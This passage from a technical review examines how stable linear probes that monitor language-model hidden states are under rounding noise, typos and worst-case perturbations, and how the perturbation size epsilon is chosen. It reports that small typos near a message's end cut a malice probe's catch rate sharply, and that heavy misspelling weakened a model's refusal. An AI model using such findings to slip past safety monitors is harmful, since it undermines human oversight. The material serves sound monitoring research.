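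Because the curve is divided by d(1), a flat curve means only that the change is small compared with the difference between the two prompts. The later layers may not have removed it, so a probe could still detect it. Suppose the interpolation moves an early hidden state by a distance of 1, and the residual stream carries this change unaltered to the last layer. If the two prompts' hidden states are 100 apart there, the curve rises by only 1%, but the output of a probe whose weights point along the perturbation still changes by the full w·δ.

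Janiak and colleagues report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) observed plateaus in Gemma-2-9B using rotations in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, so the exception may depend on the version of Gemma or on the method.

### Flattening builds up layer by layer

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) recorded the response of GPT-2 Large at every layer after the interpolation instead of only at the end. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. When they kept the number of layers between the change and the reading fixed and moved both through the model, plateaus appeared at every depth, though early layers sharpened them more. With no layers in between, a straight interpolation gives a straight line because the hidden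 state being read is the interpolated vector itself.

The MLP blocks were responsible for the plateaus. When Shinkle and Heimersheim held each attention block's output at its average over all the interpolation steps, the plateaus hardly changed. Doing the same to the MLP outputs eliminated them. Attention could also have produced plateaus, since softmax weights stay flat and then switch, as in the two-token head described earlier, but it wasn't the main cause here. The MLPs responded weakly to changes on the plateaus and strongly at the boundary. The same layers can therefore damp a small perturbation of one message but magnify an equal perturbation of another whose hidden state lies near a boundary.

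Finlayson and colleagues extended the rotation to a full circle and measured how fast the output of a few layers moved as θ increased. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the output moved slowly around real hidden states and fastest about 90 degrees away on either side. They call the slow areas attracting basins, because the layers bring hidden states within them closer together relative to those outside. A path between two real hidden states usually crossed a barrier where the output moved fast, whereas synthetic vectors with matching statistics tended to share one basin. The height of this barrier distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. Some of these experiments removed all earlier text except a start marker to isolate the MLPs, so the basins may look different in a long conversation.

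They also tested whether the basins affect the output by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. For each token, they chose the strength that placed the hidden state at the slowest point of the next basin. On web text, the model's most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength found on separate data. The gain is modest, but it supports the view that a perturbation's effect depends on whether it crosses a barrier. If it doesn't, later layers tend to draw the hidden state back.

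### Whether some directions are special

Interest in plateaus comes from the theory of superposition, which proposes that models represent more features than a hidden state has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature also adds small unwanted amounts along other features' directions. A model that computes with these features would need to suppress the small amounts while still responding to the features that are active. If so, a perturbation along one feature's direction should affect the output more than an equally long one along a direction that mixes many features.

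Heimersheim and Mendel found early support for this in GPT-2. Moving a hidden state toward another real hidden state changed the output sooner than moving it toward a random vector with a similar distribution. A commenter on their report objected that superposition isn't needed to explain the result, since a model that behaves correctly has to give similar outputs for similar inputs, and a model that reads information along certain directions will be sensitive to those directions. Heimersheim later noted that he was less confident in the sensitive-directions result because a problem with the random baseline might explain much of it.

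A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing a hidden state with this reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original, according to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024). The reconstruction errors seemed to fall in directions to which the model was unusually sensitive. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the comparison with an improved baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* and found that the errors no longer had an abnormally large effect. They also found that dictionary directions influenced the output more when they came from autoencoders that use fewer directions at a time.

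Giglemiani and colleagues measured how much the direction of a perturbation matters in GPT-2 small, where hidden states near the start have a typical length of about 56. When they moved hidden states toward other real hidden states, the output changed fastest after an average distance of 20.6. The average was 26.2 when they moved them toward random vectors with the same mean and covariance. The standard deviation was about 5 for both, so the two distributions overlapped considerably. Part of the gap may also come from the weakness in the baseline.

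Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a test that compares directions with their own mixtures. They rotated hidden states at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, at the last token of 30 five-token texts, and measured the median change at the second-to-last layer. For two directions, they recorded the angles θ₁ and θ₂ at which the response reached a threshold. They then rotated toward mixtures of the two, with weights cos φ and sin φ, and fitted an exponent p to the angles θ at which the mixtures reached the same threshold:

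(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

If p = 2, this is an ellipse, and mixtures are as effective as the two pure directions after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. If p is larger, mixtures need a larger angle to have the same effect. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the sine of the angle must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as for either direction alone. The last column below applies this formula to the mean exponents.

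| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: difference between average hidden states for two sets of prompts | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder dictionary | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4% |
| MELBO: found by maximising the later response | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3% |
| Differences between randomly paired hidden states | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | under 1% |
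| Directions of greatest variance (PCA) | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | under 1% |

The fourth row is the most useful control because its directions have the same construction as the contrastive ones but no shared concept, which addresses much of the worry about unfair baselines. The contrastive result also held in five other models, at other layers and with other measures of the response. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the contrastive directions toward random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

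The privilege is statistically clear but small for a mixture of two directions. If the same formula applied to an even mixture of 1,000 equally sensitive directions, the mixture would have to go about 1.6 times as far as a single direction with p = 2.3. The test also adjusts for each direction's sensitivity before comparing directions, and sensitivity varies far more. Measured by KL divergence, the least and most responsive directions differed by a factor of up to about 70.

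The exponent may be too low because the tested directions only approximate the model's real features. In a toy network whose features are known, the true directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6. But a high exponent doesn't establish that a direction is a feature, because in preliminary searches Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features. They also acknowledge that plateaus might reflect general robustness acquired in training, or a tendency to push hidden states back toward those that text usually produces, without the model correcting individual features.

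### Reading at the perturbed layer or later

Suppose the perturbation enters at one layer and a probe with weights w′ reads a later layer at the same token position. Let M be the Jacobian of the layers in between. A small δ changes the later hidden state by about Mδ, and the later score by

w′·(Mδ) = w′·δ + w′·(what the blocks add in response to δ)

The residual stream carries δ forward in full, so the change along w′ can shrink only if the blocks add something that opposes it.

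In the running example (‖w‖₂ = 0.5, margin 3), a δ of length 6 pointing opposite to w flips the classification of a probe at the perturbed layer. Suppose a second probe eight layers later has the same weights and the same margin. If the blocks in between cancel 80% of δ, and anything else they add is at right angles to w, the second probe's score falls by only 0.6 and the message stays flagged.

Flipping the second probe takes a perturbation of length 30 along w, five times the first probe's radius, but a shorter perturbation in another direction may also flip it. Suppose the layers in between also turn a change along a direction u, at right angles to w, into a change along w with 0.9 times its length. A perturbation with component a along w and b along u then changes the second probe's score by 0.5 × (0.2a + 0.9b). The steepest slope is 0.5 × √(0.2² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.46, so the radius is 3/0.46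 ≈ 6.5. The second probe is therefore almost as easy to flip as the first, by a vector that points mostly along u. Damping the attack on one probe doesn't protect another, so a test through several layers has to search for the worst direction again.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) suggests that both damping and redirection occur in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that David and colleagues probed. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues added a vector associated with a concept, such as "betrayal" or "origami", and followed its effect through the later layers. The component of the change along the added vector decayed roughly exponentially, though they plot the decay without giving a rate. The cosine between the perturbed and unperturbed hidden states also returned toward 1, but this is weaker evidence of damping, because the cosine would also rise if δ stayed the same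 and the hidden states got longer.

A perturbation's effects can become easier to read in later layers. In one test, Hahami and colleagues perturbed one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which one they had perturbed. At each layer, they converted the final token's hidden state into a prediction. The predictions were right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20, with 20% expected by chance. By then the information had reached a different token position, presumably in different directions. A probe for the original vector in a later layer could therefore miss most of the disturbance, and a probe with other weights could respond strongly to it.

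A test of the probe's own stability should therefore report the radius at the layer and position the probe reads, because that figure doesn't rely on other layers to damp the disturbance. If the disturbance enters earlier, for example because developers steer the model at layer 10 and probe it at layer 20, a second figure for disturbances at the earlier layer is also useful. This figure describes the probe and the intervening layers together, so it should name both layers and include the method used to search for the worst case. Unchanged replies can't replace either figure, because they depend on layers after the probe, which don't affect its score.

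The probe of David and colleagues reads the final residual stream, so no later layers can damp a change made directly to its input. A change made at an earlier layer does pass through layers that damp it. This damping across layers is separate from the fading of a typo's effect over later token positions.

None of these experiments measured what later layers do to a change along a trained probe's weights. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the model responded more to contrastive directions than to mixtures of them. Their contrastive directions include refusal and honesty, which resemble the subjects of many safety probes, so this would suggest that later layers pass on changes along a probe's weights. But a trained probe's weights can point well away from the difference in class averages, as the study of 150 probes found, so results for contrastive directions may not apply to probes.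 The decay that Hahami and colleagues found suggests the opposite, but they measured only the component along the added vector, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the total change near the end of the model. To settle the question, researchers could train probes at successive layers, perturb a hidden state along the first probe's weights, and compare the later probes' scores with those after contrastive and random perturbations of the same length.

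## How far typos and rounding errors move hidden states

Many changes to hidden states come from ordinary use rather than an attack. Users mistype words, and a server rounds its arithmetic differently from one moment to the next. Measuring how far these changes move hidden states gives a scale for judging the size of ε.

### Rounding

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the terms can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. When a language model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the order of additions depends partly on batch size, the number of messages processed together. Since batch size varies with traffic, the same message can produce slightly different hidden states at different times.

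The number format determines how coarse the rounding is. Float16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits per number, but bfloat16 has three fewer bits for the digits, which makes its rounding steps eight times as large. It uses those three bits to cover a much wider range of values. Float32 uses 32 bits and rounds far more finely than either.

Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B in bfloat16, float16 and float32 with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, and recorded hidden states at four depths. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size moved the hidden state at the last prompt token by a median of 1.3% of its length in Llama, 1.0% in Qwen and 0.5% in Gemma. In float16, the medians were about eight times smaller, at 0.17% for Llama and 0.13% for Qwen. Gemma gave no usable figures in float16 because values in its hidden states exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can hold. In float32, nearly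 all of Llama's and Qwen's hidden states were identical to the last bit, and Gemma's differed by less than one part in a million.

Hidden states can change even when the number format stays the same. In Gemma, changing the batch size within bfloat16 moved them by 0.49%, slightly more than the 0.44% from converting the whole computation from float32 to bfloat16. This comparison covers only Gemma because the two larger models needed a different GPU for float32.

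Relative to the hidden state's length, the noise grew by only about 1% per layer, far less than a worst-case bound multiplied over the layers allows. It also did not drift in a consistent direction as batches got larger. Hidden states from batch sizes 4 and 16 were no further apart than those from batch sizes 4 and 8, so each batch size acts like a new random draw of noise.

To measure the effect on verdicts, Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Some were linear probes (logistic regressions) and the others were small neural networks. At the last prompt token, 0.076% of verdicts differed between two runs, or about one in 1,300. When only the batch size changed, the rate was 0.143% in bfloat16 and 0.018% in float16, again a factor of eight. In float32, no verdict changed in 201,960 comparisons, some of them at generated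 tokens.

The running example suggests why the rates are so low. For a hidden state of length 60, a 1% shift has length 0.6, a tenth of the stability radius of 6. Even in the worst direction, this shift would lower the score by 0.3, reducing the margin from 3 to 2.7. In a random direction, it would typically change the score by about 0.005. Shifts this small can change the probe's classification only for messages that already score very close to the threshold.

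The model's choice of next token is less stable, because the two most likely tokens in a vocabulary of over 100,000 are often nearly tied. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 changed the first generated token in 2.1% of cases. The model then continues from the changed token, and by the twentieth token, 25% of the paired runs had different tokens.

Rounding errors can change a probe's verdict on generated text by changing which tokens the model generates. At the twentieth token, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the generated tokens had diverged, compared with 0.15% where they matched. The rate for diverged text stayed between 12.5% and 15.8%, whichever combination of format and batch size caused the divergence. Khatri recommends using software whose rounding doesn't depend on batch size, or running the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration before probing it. The second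 option makes the verdict on a given text repeatable, but the model may still generate a different text next time.

### Why accuracy hides changed verdicts

When there are only two possible verdicts, every changed verdict either corrects an error or creates one, and accuracy changes only by the difference between the two. The 2.76% of changed verdicts and 0.31-point change in accuracy reported earlier therefore mean that about 1.5% of verdicts changed in one direction (for example, from right to wrong) and about 1.2% in the other.

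Two runs that are each right on 900 of 1,000 messages can still disagree on as many as 200, if they make their errors on different messages. In Khatri's data, the number of changed verdicts was about twice the change in accuracy at the prompt and nine times that change by the twentieth token. A test of stability therefore has to compare two runs message by message. Changed verdicts matter to a user whose request goes through in the morning and is blocked in the afternoon. They may also matter for security, since anyone who can resubmit a borderline message gets a new draw of the noise.

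Sentiment and spam are fairly easy to classify. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they run at low false-alarm rates on harder data, where margins are smaller. Khatri also used small batches by the standards of a commercial service and left the model's weights unchanged, whereas many services quantise them (store them in fewer bits). *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes on quantised models without retraining them. Quantisation alone caused no drop comparable to that from a small amount of further training on refusals, but standard probes on Qwen2.5-3B got visibly worse with one 4-bit format, mainly in one layer.

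### Typos at the edited word and after it

David and colleagues measured how typos move hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words, they replaced a letter with an adjacent one on the keyboard, using only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. The hidden state at the edited token rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer, with no consistent trend from early to late layers. Its length stayed about the same.

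A large rotation at the typo is unsurprising because the model is processing a different token. The tokens after the typo are the same as before, so their hidden states can change only through attention. The rotation fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. A second typo added to the rotation remaining from the first. When the two were far apart, the rotation after the second was 1.8 to 2 times what the first alone would have left at the same position.

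A probe that reads the closing marker is most sensitive to errors at the end of a message. In Llama's layer 31, a wrong letter ten tokens before the marker rotated the marker's hidden state by 4.7 degrees. Replacing a final question mark with a full stop rotated the hidden state by 7.9 degrees, and replacing the question mark with a slash rotated it by 26.4 degrees. The marker's hidden states in two unrelated prompts differed by 34.6 degrees on average in the same layer.

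The rotation of 43 to 56 degrees at the edited word isn't comparable with the average of 34.6 degrees between unrelated prompts at the closing marker. Every prompt has the same token at the marker, which presumably keeps the hidden states closer together than they would be at two different words. But in a short message, the marker is never far from the typo. When David and colleagues misspelled the country in "What is the capital of France?" as "Crance", the marker's hidden state rotated by 44.2 degrees, more than the average between unrelated prompts. The model pointed out the misspelling and answered "Paris".

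### From angles to relative sizes

As in the plateau experiments, a rotation by θ moves a hidden state a distance of 2‖h‖ sin(θ/2), because the perturbation is the base of an isosceles triangle whose equal sides have length ‖h‖. Its relative size is therefore

‖δ‖/‖h‖ = 2 sin(θ/2)

For rotations of up to about 30 degrees, the distance a hidden state moves, divided by its length, is close to the angle in radians. Cosine similarity, which many papers report instead, makes large differences look small. A 30-degree rotation moves a hidden state about three times as far as a 10-degree one, but the cosine similarities are 0.866 and 0.985.

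The formula assumes that the hidden state's length doesn't change. If the length changes by a factor k, the relative size is √(1 + k² − 2k cos θ). The change in length matters most at small angles. For example, a rotation of 4.7 degrees has a relative size of 0.08 on its own, but 0.13 if the hidden state also gets 10% longer.

The table puts rounding and typos on one scale. For rounding, the angle is the largest that a shift of that size could cause.

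| Change | Angle | Relative size | Distance if the hidden state has length 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different batch size, float16 | under 0.1° | 0.0013–0.0017 | 0.1 |
| Different batch size, bfloat16 | under 0.8° | 0.005–0.013 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Missing space ten tokens before the marker | 3.4° | 0.06 | 3.6 |
| Wrong letter ten tokens before the marker | 4.7° | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| Final question mark becomes a full stop | 7.9° | 0.14 | 8.3 |
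| Final question mark becomes a slash | 26.4° | 0.46 | 27 |
| A different prompt | 34.6° | 0.59 | 36 |

The rounding figures are medians over several layers of up to three models, measured at the end of plain text. The other figures are for one layer of Llama, measured at the closing marker. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, but even a mild typo moves the hidden state about five or more times as far as rounding does.

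Whether a shift flips the verdict depends on its direction as well as its size, so the distances alone don't show how often verdicts change. In the running example, the wrong letter ten tokens away moves the hidden state by 4.9, which is less than the radius of 6, so it can't flip the verdict. Swapping the question mark for a full stop moves it by 8.3, but this flips the verdict only if the shift has a cosine of at least 6/8.3 ≈ 0.72 with the worst direction. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is 1/64. David and colleagues don't report how much of each shift lay along their probe's weights, so finding the effect on verdicts requires testing the probe.

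### Which probes lose most

Their main test combined up to five small errors near the end of a message: a question mark changed to a full stop, a typo in the last word, another a few words earlier, a misplaced capital, and a final full stop added or removed. These errors changed 3.3 characters on average and caused the linear probe's 12-point loss described earlier, from 97.4% to 85.4%.

The median change in a malicious message's score rounded to 0.000, but one in twenty scores fell by at least 0.49. These scores appear to be probabilities, which barely change near 0 and 1 even when the raw score s changes a lot. If s falls from 10 to 7, for example, the probability of malice falls by less than 0.001. So the raw scores of the other messages may have moved more than the median suggests.

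A second test put a typo in every other word. The table shows the percentage-point change in the catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Probe | Errors near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, closing marker only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small network, average of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
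| Maximum-based, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging over 16 tokens removed most of the loss from errors near the end. The small network had the smallest loss in the first test and by far the largest in the second, so testing only one kind of typo can't show which probe is more stable. The gap between the attention and maximum-based probes is too small to matter because each figure varied by more than a point across the five data splits.

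David and colleagues argue that the probe fails on messages the model itself understands. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare responses to 594 pairs of clean and misspelled prompts, and it judged that the model had understood the same request in 94.6% of pairs. The responses were equivalent in 82% to 96% of cases when the errors were near the end of the prompt, depending on the model and the type of prompt, but in only 50% to 76% when every second word had a typo.

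Heavy misspelling also weakened the model's refusals. Llama refused to help someone break into the Pentagon when the request was spelled normally. When half the words were misspelled, it declined but then described the building's security measures. The typos therefore sometimes changed the behaviour that the probe was supposed to predict, so the second test doesn't measure only faults in the probe.

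### Reading later, or training on typos

Since a typo's effect fades over the following tokens, David and colleagues tried moving the probe further from the typo. They appended about 30 fixed tokens to the user's message, read the hidden state at the end of these, and removed them before the model replied. The server has to run only the added tokens, because the model stores intermediate results for those it has already read. The linear probe, retrained at the new position, caught 99.3% of malicious messages without typos and 98.7% with typos near the end, a loss of 0.6 points instead of 12.0.

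The extra tokens added less than 4 milliseconds when the server processed one message at a time. For a batch of 32 short messages, they added 71 milliseconds to a processing time of about 200 milliseconds.

Fading may not explain the whole improvement. In a separate comparison, putting the extra text in a system block instead of the user's message roughly halved the remaining rotation at layer 31, reducing it by about 9 degrees. This implies that about 9 degrees remained even in the system block, more than the 4.7 degrees from a wrong letter ten tokens before the marker. Messages without typos were also easier to classify at the new position, so larger margins there may account for part of the gain.

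Their other remedy was to leave the probe at the closing marker and train it on misspelled text, with a random mix of one to four kinds of error in each message. The catch rate fell from 97.5% on clean messages to 93.8% on the five-error test. Changing a final full stop to a slash lowered it to 93.8% on its own, as much as all five errors together, even though that change was among the errors used in training.

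Both remedies look weaker on unfamiliar data. The figures above are for one layer of one model, tested on messages from the same 29 datasets as the training messages. When David and colleagues trained on 28 datasets and tested on the one left out, the linear probe's accuracy fell from over 99% to 77.5%, even without typos. It flagged 99.6% of the conversations in APIGen-MT, a set of harmless exchanges in which a model uses software tools.

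On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and benign messages, the linear probe caught an average of only 38.9% of malicious messages at a 1% false alarm rate, and 35.4% after the errors near the end. The drop was only 3.5 points mainly because the probe already missed most malicious messages without the errors. On AgentDojo, a collection of attacks on software agents, it caught just 0.5% before the errors. On the two datasets where it still worked well, its catch rate fell from 93.5% to 85.4% and from 82.4% to 71.2%, similar to the original loss.

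The appended text raised the average catch rate on these seven datasets to 47.2% without typos, but typos lowered that rate by 4.5 points. The text made the probe better at classifying unfamiliar messages but no less sensitive to typos in them. The loss of 0.6 points therefore applies only to the kinds of message the probe was trained on.

### Whether the information survives the edit

A probe can fail after a text edit because the hidden states have crossed its fixed boundary, or because the two classes have become harder to separate. Retraining the probe on edited text helps distinguish the two. Retraining the malice probe recovered 8.4 of the 12.0 points lost, so most of the information was still available after those small errors.

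Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation and translation into French or Spanish. On simple, unaltered statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Separation deteriorated as the text became more surprising to the model, even though new probes were trained and tested on each altered version. Probes with a small neural network also deteriorated, so the limits of a flat boundary don't fully explain the decline.

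Many of these edits changed the text more than three mistyped characters would, and whether a statement is true may be a subtler property than whether a message is an attack. Still, the result limits how much a better-placed boundary can recover.

The type of edit also affects how much the hidden states change. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied six kinds of edit to 300 Wikipedia passages: random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms, and shuffled tokens. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between two sets of vectors, to compare GPT-2's hidden states before and after each edit. Similarity generally fell as the edits became more frequent. Random characters and typos reduced it most, while shuffling left it comparatively high.

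The method partly explains that ranking. A typo can split one token into two, which shifts every later token by one position, so the comparison pairs hidden states from different words. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this. The edit rates aren't equivalent either, because if 5% of characters are wrong, about 23% of five-letter words contain an error.

A CKA score can't be converted into an ε, because CKA ignores any shift that is the same for every hidden state and any rotation of the whole set. Either could flip a fixed probe's predictions. Khatri found a CKA of at least 0.995 after rounding at the prompt, but the small relative shifts are better evidence that rounding is harmless there.

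Chan and colleagues also compared random token replacements with ones chosen by HotFlip, a gradient-based attack, at the same positions. HotFlip's replacements disrupted GPT-2's hidden states and predictions more. The size of the internal change therefore depends on which tokens are substituted as well as how many, so an attacker may shift hidden states further than ordinary typos would with the same number of edits.

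### The same hidden states, read in two ways

The stability of a reading also depends on the method used to take it. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of reading hidden states in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. The first was to list the active entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, many of which people can label with a concept. The second was to use a linear probe for a broad property, such as whether a prompt was harmful.

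One study replaced or appended a single token, searching for the choice that most disrupted the autoencoder. In the main untargeted tests, only about 20% to 30% of the active dictionary entries stayed the same. Even replacing a token with an ordinary synonym, with no search, changed roughly 30% of them. Yet across three models and four datasets, the searched edits raised the linear probes' miss rate by 0 to 4.5 percentage points.

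A small shift in a hidden state can change the autoencoder's list of active concepts more easily than a linear probe's classification, because the autoencoder has many cutoffs and the probe has only one. If the autoencoder keeps the 50 largest entries, and the fiftieth and fifty-first are almost equal, a tiny shift can swap them. Several such swaps change the list considerably. A hidden state far from the probe's threshold can move a long way without changing the classification.

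Li and colleagues conclude that the edits left the model's hidden states largely unchanged, but the probes can't establish that, because a linear probe's output stays the same when a hidden state moves at right angles to the probe's weights. The results also don't show that linear probes withstand attack, because the search targeted the autoencoder.

Rounding also changed nearest neighbours more than probe verdicts, though the contrast was milder. When Khatri changed the batch size in bfloat16, the ten nearest neighbours of a hidden state at the prompt overlapped by about 95% between runs, and 0.14% of probe verdicts changed. A monitor that classifies a message by its nearest neighbours could therefore be less stable than a linear probe on the same hidden states.

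## How epsilon is chosen and what it means

Choosing ε is easier for images than for hidden states, because every pixel has the same range. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and requires the perturbed image to stay in that range. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, so an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets each pixel move by up to eight levels. A person can also check that a perturbed photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

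The entries of a hidden state have no common range. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, point out that pixels have comparable distributions, while each entry of a hidden state may have its own. They imposed a range by clipping perturbed entries to the smallest and largest values among the unperturbed entries in the same batch. If all entries share those two limits, as the wording suggests, a few entries with very large values set the range, and the clipping hardly restricts the others. People also can't tell by looking at the 4,096 numbers in a perturbed hidden state whether it still represents a request for malware.

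### The radius depends on the model's units

Take a linear probe with score s = w·h + b. Multiply every hidden state by a positive number c and divide the weights by c. The score stays the same:

(w/c)·(ch) + b = w·h + b

But the stability radius is now

|s − t| / ‖w/c‖₂ = c · |s − t| / ‖w‖₂

which is c times the old one. In the running example, the hidden state has length 60, the weight vector has length 0.5 and the score is 3 above the threshold, so the radius is 6. With c = 10, the hidden state has length 600 and the radius is 60, yet the probe gives every message the same verdict as before.

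In a plain stack of ReLU layers, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by a positive constant c and dividing the next layer's incoming weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged, because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x). However, every radius becomes c times as large, only at the first of these two layers. Rescaling can therefore reverse a ranking of such layers by radius without changing what the network does.

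In a transformer with RMSNorm, multiplying the embedding table and the output of every attention and MLP block by c scales the whole residual stream by c. Normalisation divides out c before each block and before the final prediction. (For this to be exact, the small constant inside RMSNorm must be multiplied by c².) The model therefore produces exactly the same text, but all its hidden-state radii are c times as large.

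Values of ε alone therefore can't be compared between models. Layers of one transformer share the same factor, but their hidden states differ in length, so the same ε can still be a large relative change at one layer and a small one at another. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a model to forget hazardous knowledge by pushing its hidden states at one layer toward a random vector. When they perturbed the model two layers earlier, they had to use a smaller ε, or the model failed to forget. This could be because hidden states are shorter at the earlier layer or because the layers in between amplify the perturbation.

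L∞ radii also depend partly on the choice of axes. RMSNorm depends on a vector's length, which rotation doesn't change. Once the learned constants γᵢ have been merged into the weights that follow them, one can therefore rotate the whole residual stream, counter-rotate every matrix that reads it, and get the same model. This changes L∞ radii even though L2 radii stay the same. If the probe's 4,096 weights are all the same size, the L∞ radius in the running example is 0.094. After a rotation that puts all the weight on one entry, it is 6. For images, the axes are pixels and have a meaning of their own. The axes of a trained hidden state aren't completely arbitrary either, since a few entries have unusually large values.

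### A fixed radius found by trial

The simplest rule is ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε for a fixed number ε. In latent adversarial training (training under worst-case changes to hidden states), researchers usually choose ε by training with several values and keeping the one that gives the best mix of robustness and ordinary performance. Sheshadri and colleagues did this in all their experiments.

Two papers that used latent adversarial training report the limits they used. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used it as a baseline when comparing jailbreak defences. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, used it to stop models from repeating names and other sensitive details in private documents. The table adds limits from work on token embeddings and from two small-scale studies described earlier.

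| Work | Model | Where the perturbation enters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assogba and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B | Embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 | L2, 6.0 |
| Duddu and He | Ministral-8B | Layers 7, 16, 25, 32 of 36 | L2, 2.0 |
| Duddu and He | Gemma-2-9B | Layers 8, 19, 29, 38 of 42 | L2, 2.0 |
| Duddu and He | OLMo-2-7B | Layers 6, 14, 22, 29 of 32 | L2, 2.0 |
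| Xhonneux and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | Token embeddings | L2, 5% of average embedding length |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Token embeddings | L2, 7.5% of average embedding length |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Input vectors | L∞, 0.001 (at most 0.028 in L2) |
| Quigley and Maynard | GRU with 64-number hidden state | Hidden state | L2, 0.5 |

Both 2026 papers perturbed Gemma-2-9B at layer 8, one with a limit of 6.0 and the other with 2.0. Because the model and layer are the same, the difference comes from the papers' training goals and searches for good settings, not from the scale of the hidden states. Neither limit therefore measures how much disturbance Gemma can tolerate.

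The same epsilon can also allow very different changes at different places in a model. If token embeddings have length 1, as in the earlier examples, any two are at most 2 apart, so a ball of radius 6.0 around one embedding contains the entire vocabulary. Around a hidden state of length 60, the same radius allows a change of at most 10% of that length. Layer numbers don't transfer well between models either, since layer 24 is three quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B but just past the middle of Gemma-2-9B.

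Results from trying different values of ε can be hard to interpret, even within one study. Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned seven Gemma models with different settings, including values of ε from 0.00125 to 0.3. In their main text, they associate a larger ε with more robustness and less usefulness. In their appendix, they report that as ε rose from 0.0125 to 0.1, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 0 to about 0.39, and the loss of a text attack fell from about 14.9 to nearly 0. A lower attack loss means an easier attack, so in these results a larger ε goes with less robustness and more usefulness, the opposite of the trend in the main text. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that perturbation size is hard to interpret or to choose on principle.

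Choosing ε by trial and error makes sense in training, because researchers can check the trained model on ordinary text and on real attacks. Someone testing a finished probe has no such check. They could choose an ε just below the radius and report success, so a curve showing the share of messages that remain stable at each ε is more informative.

### Fractions of a length, and angles

Dividing by the vector's length removes the arbitrary factor c. The rule is

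‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ · m

where ρ is a fraction and m is either the vector's own length or the average length of such vectors. Xhonneux and colleagues used the average length of a model's token embeddings. For Gemma and Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, their main text gives a fraction of 0.1, but the list of settings for one of their two training methods gives 0.3.

In the running example, the radius of 6 is 10% of the hidden state's own length. If the average hidden state had length 40, the same radius would be 15% of the average, so a percentage is ambiguous unless it is clear which length it refers to.

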